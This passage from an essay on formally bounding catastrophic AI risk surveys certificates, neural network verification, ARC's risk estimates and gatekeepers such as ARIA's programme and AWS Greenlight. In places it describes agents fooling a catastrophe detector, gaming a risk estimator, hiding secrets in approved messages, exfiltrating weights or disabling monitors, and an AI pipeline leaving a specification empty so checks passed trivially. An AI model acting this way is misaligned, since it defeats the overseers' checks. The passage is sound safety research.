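In the three-state world, catastrophe is eventually certain, so no *V* can give a useful bound for all time. We can instead bound the probability over a fixed number of steps by letting *V* depend on the number of steps left. With *k* steps left, let *V* be (*k* − 1) millionths in *normal*, 1 percentage point more than that in *incident*, and 1 in *catastrophe*. With no steps left, let *V* be 0 in *normal* and *incident*, and still 1 in *catastrophe*. All three properties hold, and with 1,000 steps left the value in *normal* is 0.0999 percent. This is the union bound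 written as a certificate. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) develops certificates that change over time for much more complicated systems, and gets tighter bounds with them.

Setting *V* to 1 everywhere always gives a valid certificate, but it proves only that the risk is at most 100 percent. Abate and colleagues show that, for a broad class of specifications, there are certificates whose bounds are as close as desired to the true probability. Their theorem doesn't give a method for finding them, so in practice they choose a type of formula, such as a polynomial of degree 5, and have a solver search for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. Higher degrees give tighter bounds but take longer.

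### Letting a neural network propose the certificate

Polynomials are often too simple to describe where a complicated system is in danger. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions, so several groups now train one to serve as *V*. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, do this in a loop:

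1. A *learner* trains a network to satisfy the conditions on *V* at a sample of states.
2. A *verifier* divides the whole space of states into small cells. For each cell it calculates limits on the values of *V* and on how fast they can change, so that one check covers the infinitely many states in the cell.
3. If a cell fails, the verifier either splits it into smaller cells or sends it back to the learner as a counterexample.
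4. The loop ends when every cell passes.

As with a formal proof, nobody needs to trust the search. A bad or even deceptive learner can waste computation, but a correct verifier will reject any false certificate it produces. Ammann relies on this approach for systems like a neural network that controls a power grid, where a proof by hand may be hopeless. AI would search for the certificate, and the verifier would stay small enough to trust.

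Steepness is a problem for this method. For a limit of one in a million, *V* has to be a million times larger at the unsafe states than at the start, and a function that steep needs extremely small cells. Badings and colleagues have the network output the logarithm of *V*, which only needs to rise by about 14. They tested the method on small control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, in which the system must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. The controllers were neural networks themselves, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the learner was allowed to adjust them as well. The average times on one powerful workstation were:

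| System | Proven chance of success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Four systems with 2 state variables | at least 99.9999% | 42 seconds to 3 minutes |
| Triple integrator, 3 variables | at least 99.9999% | about 8 minutes |
| Planar robot, 3 variables | at least 99.99% | about 7 minutes |
| One system with 4 variables | at least 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, and only in half the runs |

A 99.9999 percent chance of success leaves a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times smaller than the 0.1 percent in the claim. The main obstacle here is the number of variables rather than the tiny probabilities, because a grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in five.

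Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, raise the limit somewhat for systems that change continuously in time. They measure the worst possible violation in each cell and train the network to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid. This works for up to five variables. A second method, which uses no grid, handles at least ten, but it shows only that, with high confidence, the conditions hold outside a small region. It gives no guarantee inside that region, while the theorem about *V* needs the conditions to hold everywhere, and a claim about extinction would depend heavily on which states the region contains.

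### State explosion

Mature model checkers can handle about 10 million states, according to *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024). *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) gives about 100 million states as the size at which models no longer fit in memory. Models can reach these sizes quickly, because 23 yes-or-no facts about the world are enough to produce over 8 million combinations, and each further fact doubles the total. This growth, known as state explosion, also limits ordinary model checking.

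A program can analyze a larger model if the model is regular, because it can store the pattern in the table of probabilities instead of the table itself. The orchard game has 22,469 states, and Volk and colleagues replace its table of nearly 45,000 transitions with a diagram of 946 nodes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that applied the same idea to models with more than 10 billion states. A model of human society would presumably be much less regular than a model of a communication protocol.

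Abstraction reduces the number of states by merging them. A model that recorded whether each of 8.3 billion people was alive would need 2 to the power of 8.3 billion states. If people are interchangeable in the model, it can record just the number alive, which takes about 8.3 billion states. Mergers of this kind lose no accuracy, and Storm can find them automatically. In the orchard game, such mergers remove 95 percent of the states.

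Most useful mergers of states lose some information. Suppose the three-state world summarizes a model with billions of states, each sorted into *normal*, *incident* or *catastrophe*. The bound of 0.1 percent remains sound if the chance of an incident is at most 0.0001 in *every* normal state and the chance of escalation is at most 0.01 in every incident state. The summary is then an overapproximation. But if a single normal state has a 10 percent chance of an incident, the summary must use 10 percent for all of them, and the bound over 1,000 steps rises to about 60 percent, even if the agent almost never enters that state.

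The solution is to split off the troublesome state and leave the rest merged. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does this while exploring the model, so it adds detail only where the bound needs it. It can also save time by leaving some of the model unexplored, which makes the result less accurate.

Composition means analysing a model in parts and combining the results. If a deployment consists of 1,000 similar days, a program can analyse one day and reuse the result, which saves memory and can be faster by orders of magnitude. The analysis of each day has to keep the whole range of trade-offs between the ways the day could end, not only the worst policy for that day, because a policy might do little harm one day but leave the next day starting from a more dangerous position.

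Parts that run at the same time are harder to separate, and they are the usual cause of state explosion. If each of 100 laboratories has a risk below 0.001 percent *whatever the others do*, the union bound puts the total risk below 0.1 percent without a combined model. The condition in italics is plausible for laboratories that never communicate, but much less so if the same agent advises all 100 of them.

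Researchers have begun to apply these tools to AI in narrower settings. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes a project that uses PRISM to seek quantitative guarantees for AI systems that analyse business processes. For larger models, progress in AI could help more than Donaldson's doubts about state explosion suggest, because an AI system might avoid the need to visit every state by finding a certificate, merging states or dividing the model into parts.

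## Can the neural network inside an agent be verified?

In the *repair* and *patch* example, the bound over all policies exceeded the 0.1 percent limit only because some policies choose *patch*. A modern agent's choices come from a neural network, so a developer whose agent never patches can use that fact only if someone proves that the network does not select *patch* for any input that describes an incident.

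### Regions in, regions out

Most questions in this field are about whether every input in one region produces an output inside another region. Here the input region would be all the readings that count as an incident, and the output region would be all outputs that make the agent carry out a repair.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. In a common design, each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Here is a network with two such neurons:

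`a = ReLU(x)`

`b = ReLU(−x)`

`y = a + b`

Suppose *x* is a reading between −1 and 1, and the agent patches only if *y* is above 1.5. We want to prove that the agent never patches.

Interval propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1. Since −*x* has the same range as *x*, *b* also lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That range is sound, but it extends past 1.5, so it proves nothing about patching.

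The range is too wide because the calculation treats *a* and *b* as independent, although both depend on the same reading. For *y* to be 2, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once. *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. In a deep network, the excess from each layer feeds into the next, so the ranges can soon become useless.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *a* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. Together the cases prove the claim. Branch and bound automates this process. It computes a bound for each case, drops the case if the bound proves that the rule holds there, and otherwise splits it again. It stops early if it finds an input that breaks the rule.

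Each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so it helps to tighten the bounds before splitting. The leading tools replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. So *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When we add these bounds, *x* cancels, so *a* + *b* is at most 1. This network needs no splitting because the linear bounds keep track of how *a* and *b* depend on *x*, which the intervals don't. Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and splitting.

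### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a solver that handled networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. They also proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a given rule is, in general, NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is an input that breaks the rule. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

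The proof disguises a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, as a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses like "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. To build the network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. Two kinds of component are enough:

- For the clause "A or B or not C", the neuron ReLU(*C* − *A* − *B*) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
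- For each variable *x*, the pair ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) outputs 0 if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, and something positive in between. This rules out answers like "half true".

An input that makes all these quantities 0 is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and if no such input exists, the problem has no solution. So a fast method for deciding whether a network of this kind can output all zeros would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

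This result describes the worst case, and many actual networks are much easier to verify. A dangerous input is a short, convincing proof that a network is unsafe, but computer scientists don't expect every safe network to have a similarly short proof of safety. Even an unlimited search might therefore end in a certificate too long to store.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 questions in total. Each tool ran on one rented machine, usually with a single graphics processor.

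The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the questions. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Advice stays within limits over a range of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
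| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same class when one or more pixels change slightly | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Medium image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class when all pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class when all pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tools have improved considerably on the aircraft networks, where the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a deliberately hard set, made up of disguised 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

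The tiny sentence classifiers, which account for nearly a third of the questions, raise the overall figure from 91 to 94 percent. "Settled" questions were also often refuted rather than proved. In 662 of the 1,080 questions about sentences, the box contained a point that the network misclassified, even though its developers had trained it to resist such errors.

The tools' answers may be wrong. The organisers scored one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, and 94 from another leading tool, NeuralSAT. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Storm now does for probabilities, but the competition does not require this yet. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. An input close to the boundary can therefore break the rule under one version of the software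 and satisfy it under another, which is a milder form of the payment program's 32-bit problem.

AI is already speeding up this work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a new verifier, Vibecheck, in about two months. It came second, settled 3,108 questions and had no incorrect answers.

### How far this is from a frontier model

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish how large those models are, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

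The type of network matters as much as its size. Language models are transformers, which contain a component called attention that multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input. Such a product cannot be split into two straight pieces, as a ReLU can. This is probably why tools that handle an image classifier with 138 million parameters struggle with vision transformers that have 76,000. These transformers have two or three layers, a simplified design and an accuracy of about 60 percent. α,β-CROWN verified 61.5 percent of the 200 test images, but this understates the share of all images it could handle, because the designers left out those that a basic method could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the designers had also left out images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and the organisers scored ten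 of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal, ZonoGPT, which works towards this kind of analysis for large GPT models. For language models, defining the input region may be a bigger obstacle than speed. If every pixel of a photograph changes by one step in 255, people still see the same photograph, so a box around the image is a sensible region. A sentence has no such box, because changing one word can reverse its meaning. The competition's sentence problems get around this by using a language model to turn a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, then drawing a box around those. But the proof then covers only the small classifier that takes the numbers as input, not the language model that produced them.

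A proof could instead cover every input, not just a small region. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. No computer could check these one at a time, so a proof about all prompts has to use some regularity in how the network works.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks compute their answers, and try to turn a network's parameters back into an algorithm that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of explanation to prove how often a small transformer is right across all its possible inputs.

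Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the networks got 99.92 percent right on average.

The networks share a simple method. Attention gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in the number's size. The network then copies the number with the most weight, which is usually the largest.

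Each proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation, applied to *any* network of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network then gives a lower bound for that network. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation:

- Brute force runs the network on every input. It takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy.
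- A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them. This takes about 34 million operations and gives an average bound of 95.3 percent.
- The shortest proofs use more of the mechanism and assume the worst about whatever they leave out. They take two to four million operations, and their average bounds range from 70 percent down to almost nothing.

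Even the middle proof is too loose to support a safety claim that limits the average error rate to 0.1 percent. The actual rate is 0.08 percent, just within the limit, but the middle proof can only show that it is below 4.7 percent. Of these proofs, only brute force can show that the rate is within the limit.

Better understanding of a network improves the trade-off. Some of the short proofs replace the table of attention weights with a simple approximation. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for networks that the approximation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, and argues that an accurate and simple account of a network should yield a tight bound and a short proof. It also lists two later applications of the method, from 2024 and 2025.

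Gross and colleagues found a problem that looks serious for larger networks. Any explanation of a network leaves small errors with no pattern, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which the errors from different parts all add up. With 100 errors of size 1, a proof must allow for a total of 100, although the total is usually around 10 if their signs are random and independent. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. If so, a useful bound may hold for a large network even though no proof of it is short enough to write down.

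### Estimates instead of proofs

One alternative is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, studies *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relationship. These arguments produce estimates that later arguments can overturn.

We can try this on the two-neuron network. Suppose that *x* is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. Then *a* and *b* are each 0 half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If we treat them as independent, both are positive a quarter of the time, and their sum exceeds 1.5 in an eighth of those cases. The estimated chance of patching is therefore one in 32, or about 3 percent. The real chance is 0, and we can correct the estimate by noting that *a* and *b* are never positive together.

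The same reasoning can also make the estimate too low. If the second neuron were another copy of ReLU(*x*), the estimate would still be 3 percent, but the real chance would be 12.5 percent.

For larger networks, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) algorithms estimate the averages, spreads and correlations of the neurons in one layer, then use these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a target for such methods, called the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. People might not be able to understand the explanation, since only the algorithm has to use it. A stronger version of the conjecture adds that finding the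 explanation takes about as long as training the network, so training and the safety check together would take about twice as long as training alone.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results so far concern much simpler cases than a trained language model. In 2025 it found an algorithm that competes with sampling in experiments on networks with random parameters, and had a sketch of a proof. It had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. In *returning to arc*, its returning executive director calls the wider agenda an ambitious bet and expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

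### Estimating outputs that almost never happen

ARC has also tested estimates on small trained transformers. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) asks how often a particular token gets the network's top score when the inputs come from a known source, such as English or Spanish text. The probabilities of interest run from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, so a few thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly never show the token. Two kinds of method do better:

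- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples those more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this by giving each one less weight.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* looks at the numbers inside the network just before the output. It splits each set of numbers into the part that most affects the token's score and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. From 10,000 runs it gets 100 million artificial cases. It relies on the two parts being independent, so it is a heuristic argument in the sense above.

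On the two-layer transformer and one other, the better version of importance sampling cut the average error score by more than half compared with guessing the same probability for every token. The decomposition cut it by 28 and 41 percent. Hilton explains in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that ARC then moved on to theory about simpler networks.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued the experiments with transformers of one, two and four layers. They found that importance sampling often gives the rarest tokens an estimated probability of zero because it finds no input that produces them. The decomposition avoids this but tends to overestimate the probability because it treats dependent parts as independent.

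Their own method reaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method discards the internal states furthest from producing the token, copies the others, and randomly alters the copies while keeping them typical of the network. It beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one, as long as the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks might prefer an estimator with that tendency.

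### What an estimate gives up

*Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in 10^18, and roughly three million samples are enough to estimate it. Without assuming independence, the best sound bound is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. If all three failures have the same hidden cause, the estimate that assumes independence is too low by that factor.

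The matching sampling principle would not be enough for rare catastrophes, either. If the true chance is one in a billion, an estimate from 10,000 random samples has a typical error of about three in ten million, or 300 times the true chance. An algorithm that always answered "zero" would have a smaller error. ARC hopes that methods which match sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained ones, because training creates structure that an explanation can use. That improvement would matter most for rare catastrophes, but it remains a conjecture.

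A risk estimate can also become misleading if developers train a model to lower it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This training can lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer, or by finding a model whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training. A sound upper bound doesn't have this weakness, because training can lower it only by finding a network whose true risk is no higher than the new bound.

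So an estimate cannot prove the 0.1 percent claim as a sound bound could. It could still be good evidence about networks for which every sound bound is close to 100 percent, which probably now include every frontier model.

### From outputs to effects

Suppose all of this succeeds, and a developer proves that the agent's network never selects *patch* in an incident. A proof about inputs and outputs alone doesn't show that repairing is safe, because that depends on the world model. The proof also assumes that the readings are right. If a sensor fails and an incident looks normal, the input lies outside the region the proof covers.

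For the aircraft networks, the world model would describe how both aircraft move. Some tools can combine such a model with the network and analyse the whole loop, in which each output changes the next input. CORA, an entrant in the 2026 competition, does this for problems like keeping a car at a safe distance from others.

Whether an agent's email is harmless can depend on who receives it and what the agent sent the day before, so there may be no region of outputs that is safe in every situation. ARC's approach instead uses a second AI system, a "catastrophe detector", to judge each output. ARC acknowledges that a smarter agent could learn to fool the detector.

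## Can the agent's actions be verified instead of the agent?

The payment program never pays out more than 100 dollars, and the proof holds wherever the requests come from, even if the source is a neural network with a trillion parameters that nobody understands. So a developer who cannot verify an agent's network may still be able to verify a small program that allows or blocks each action the agent attempts. Researchers call such a program a gatekeeper, a shield or a reference monitor, depending on their field.

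### How a gatekeeper works

The basic cycle has four steps:

1. The untrusted model proposes an action, such as a payment, a command or a valve setting. It may attach a proof that the action is acceptable.
2. The gatekeeper holds the action back and tests it against a policy, using a model of whatever the action affects. If there is a proof, the gatekeeper only has to check it.
3. If the action passes, the gatekeeper carries it out and updates its record of the current state.
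4. If the action fails, the gatekeeper refuses it, or hands control to a simple fallback.

In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to protected data, that no program can bypass or alter, and that is small enough to verify. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code* to let an operating system safely run code from a stranger. The system publishes a policy, for instance that a program may touch only its own memory. The stranger supplies a program with a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running anything. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

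Requiring the agent to attach a proof that its action is acceptable shifts the hard work from the gatekeeper to the agent. Without a proof, the gatekeeper has to work out whether the action is acceptable, usually within a fraction of a second, so the policy it enforces has to be fairly simple.

A *runtime shield* does most of this work in advance. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015, and others later applied it to agents that learn by trial and error. A program starts from a model of the system and marks the forbidden states. It then marks each state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. When the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Some shields work with probabilities. In the *repair* and *patch* example, such a shield would block *patch*, which is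 enough to bring the bound back under 0.1 percent.

A gatekeeper that can only refuse actions enforces safety properties but not liveness properties, as Fred Schneider showed in 2000.

### Staying recoverable

Some actions are harmless now but make harm unavoidable later. Lui Sha's *Simplex* architecture, which grew out of work on control systems in the 1990s, lets a gatekeeper catch such actions without forecasting everything the agent will do next. It adds a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and the gatekeeper checks only whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the proposed action.

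For example, suppose a vehicle must never pass a certain line. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and then it moves a number of metres equal to its new speed. The backup always brakes. From speed *v*, braking carries the vehicle another (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 metres, or *v*(*v* − 1)/2. A state is recoverable if the line is at least that far away.

The vehicle is 20 metres from the line at speed 5, and the agent proposes speeding up to 6. That would leave 14 metres, but stopping from speed 6 takes 15, so the gatekeeper rejects the action. Staying at speed 5 would leave 15 metres, and stopping from that speed takes 10, so the gatekeeper allows it. It allows the same action once more, which leaves exactly 10 metres. The backup then has to brake, and the vehicle stops at the line.

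The proof that the vehicle never passes the line is also by induction. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, every approved action leads to a recoverable state, and the backup takes over if the agent proposes nothing acceptable. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, even though the gatekeeper checks only one step ahead. If the guarantee is only probabilistic, the risks of the approved actions add up as before, and the chance that the backup fails must be added to them.

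Ammann describes the same arrangement for energy and transport systems, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour has a certificate. It suits systems that have something like a brake. An agent that sends email has no equivalent, because nobody can recall a message that someone has read. Switching the agent off would not stop people it had persuaded, or copies of it on other machines. To use this design to prevent extinction, someone would have to define the states from which humanity could still recover, which requires modelling much more than the agent.

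### Hardware that refuses to act without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building safeguards into the machines that a dangerous AI would need. Their *provably compliant hardware* would check a formal rule, called a provable contract, before doing anything. A compliant graphics processor would run only code that carries a proof of its safety, and a compliant DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that come with such a proof. Higher-level contracts would govern how people change the rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

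Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design, build and spread a virus. The design software would not produce a design without proof that it is safe for humans. The data centre would not run uncertified programs, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly. The group would have to get past every check. To stop people from opening the hardware and removing the check, they suggest chips that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering.

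They expect that the AI systems society relies on would mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. People would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. One existing checker, for the proof language Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python.

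Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful AI may well find one, and a malicious AI would exploit it. They also reject weaker evidence of safety, because a clever adversary can manufacture evidence for a false claim but cannot prove it.

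If a finite system has a complete formal description and no proof of its safety exists, then some violation must be possible, since a list of all its reachable states would otherwise serve as a proof. But that proof might be too long for any computer to store, so a system can be perfectly safe, with nothing for an attacker to exploit, even though nobody will ever find a proof. For drones and laboratories, the argument also needs a formal description that includes everything an attacker could use. The claim that only a proof gives a *guarantee* still seems right, but it is close to true by definition, and it doesn't imply that only a proof could bring the risk below 0.1 percent.

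*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists smaller projects that could test the idea, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. One commenter, who had declined to be a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet up to 10,000 dollars that nobody would have made such a lock by the end of 2026, either because nobody tried or because the attempt failed. The commenter called the lock a compact test of the whole approach. The lock isolates the physical part of the problem, because "the lock stays shut without the key" is easy to specify.

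### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took a version of this plan to ARIA, which backed it with £59 million. ARIA described the goal as a gatekeeper, built from scientific world models and mathematical proofs, that would give AI the quantitative guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The gatekeeper would be an AI system. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) lists balancing an electricity grid and optimising clinical trials as possible uses, each with its own agreed limits.

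The original programme had three parts. The first was to build a language for models and specifications, and a platform for checking proofs. The second was to develop machine learning that could write the models and train agents that come with proofs. The third was to use a gatekeeper in a real industry. Success there was supposed to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

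The machine-learning part ended in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would probably soon have the abilities that a specialised team was supposed to develop, and that he would more likely than not select no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

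ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of industrial applications, which was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general chat service. According to the programme page of Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, the plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, which AI progress had proved wrong.

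In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives up on the gatekeeper consensus, or at least on it arriving in time, and aims to make society more resilient to AI. AI agents would produce verified software and hardware on a large scale, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call sought teams to build and verify such components and other teams to attack them. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.

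The change of plan matters for the extinction claim because a gatekeeper restrains only the agents behind it. A developer might prove a 0.1 percent bound for one agent while someone else runs an equally capable agent with no gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that all powerful hardware require proofs, but that would need even broader agreement than the agreement ARIA stopped counting on. Hardening the targets works without anyone's agreement. It lowers the total risk from all agents by an amount that nobody can easily calculate, but it doesn't produce a bound for any particular agent.

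### A theorem about containment

Other groups have built gatekeepers for the software agents that companies already use. These agents consist of a language model and a *framework*, the ordinary program that passes the model's requests to files, tools and networks. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the framework and assume the model could make any request.

The framework accepts a fixed set of action types. The policy is a condition on each step, which can mention the state before the step, the action, the effect that the framework produces and the state afterwards. The theorem has two premises:

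- An abstract model of the framework obeys the policy at every step, for *every* possible sequence of actions.
- Every step of a detailed model of the framework corresponds to a step of the abstract model with the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

These premises imply that the detailed model obeys the policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions. Replacing each step in any run of the detailed model with the corresponding abstract step gives a run of the abstract model. That run obeys the policy by the first premise, so the original run does too by the second. The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it holds however intelligent or deceptive the agent is.

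The theorem applies to a running agent only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework's list of actions. Moon and Varshney call this assumption *effect exclusivity*. It fails if the agent reaches the network through a bug in the operating system, so they recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox too. The guarantee also depends on the policy, the correspondence between the two models, the verification tool Dafny and its compiler being correct.

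They verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its own folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. An AI pipeline wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The pipeline ran four times, on two workflows. When it had access to the source code of a workflow that didn't fit its template, it left part of the specification empty, so the condition held trivially, and the quality checks did not detect this.

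The guarantee weakens as the interface allows more actions. If an approved tool runs any command the agent types, the theorem is still true but excludes very little. Moon and Varshney argue that many of the most feared actions, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server or disabling a monitoring system, must cross the boundary at some point. That is plausible as long as forbidden traffic looks different from permitted traffic. But an agent allowed to write to an approved address could hide a secret in an ordinary message, and a rule that checks only addresses would let it through.

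### Amazon's Greenlight

In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* announced a service that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks it against written rules. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt-level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* reports a typical example from the company, in which an agent may refund up to $100 and must pass anything larger to a person. This limit is very similar to the payment program's, but it applies to each refund separately.

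A year later, Amazon's cloud division introduced a preview of a more ambitious service, AWS Greenlight. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* explains how it works. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default, and a company chooses which to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's documents and records. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. People approve the rules, and the service enforces them outside the agent's own software, where the agent cannot change them.

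Greenlight can prove that no combination of tool calls in the model breaks a given rule. If a combination does break the rule, Greenlight shows it to the user as a counterexample. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves an agent cannot break a specified rule.

Shawn Bice of AWS told the Czech magazine Computertrends, in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, that the proof applies only to the rules and the system that a company has specified and modelled. He added that each company must decide which outcomes matter and that Greenlight is one tool among several. These limits don't support the broader promise in Amazon's own announcement, reported in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents under Greenlight can be trusted even with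 high-stakes tasks.

### When the gatekeeper cannot be sure of the facts

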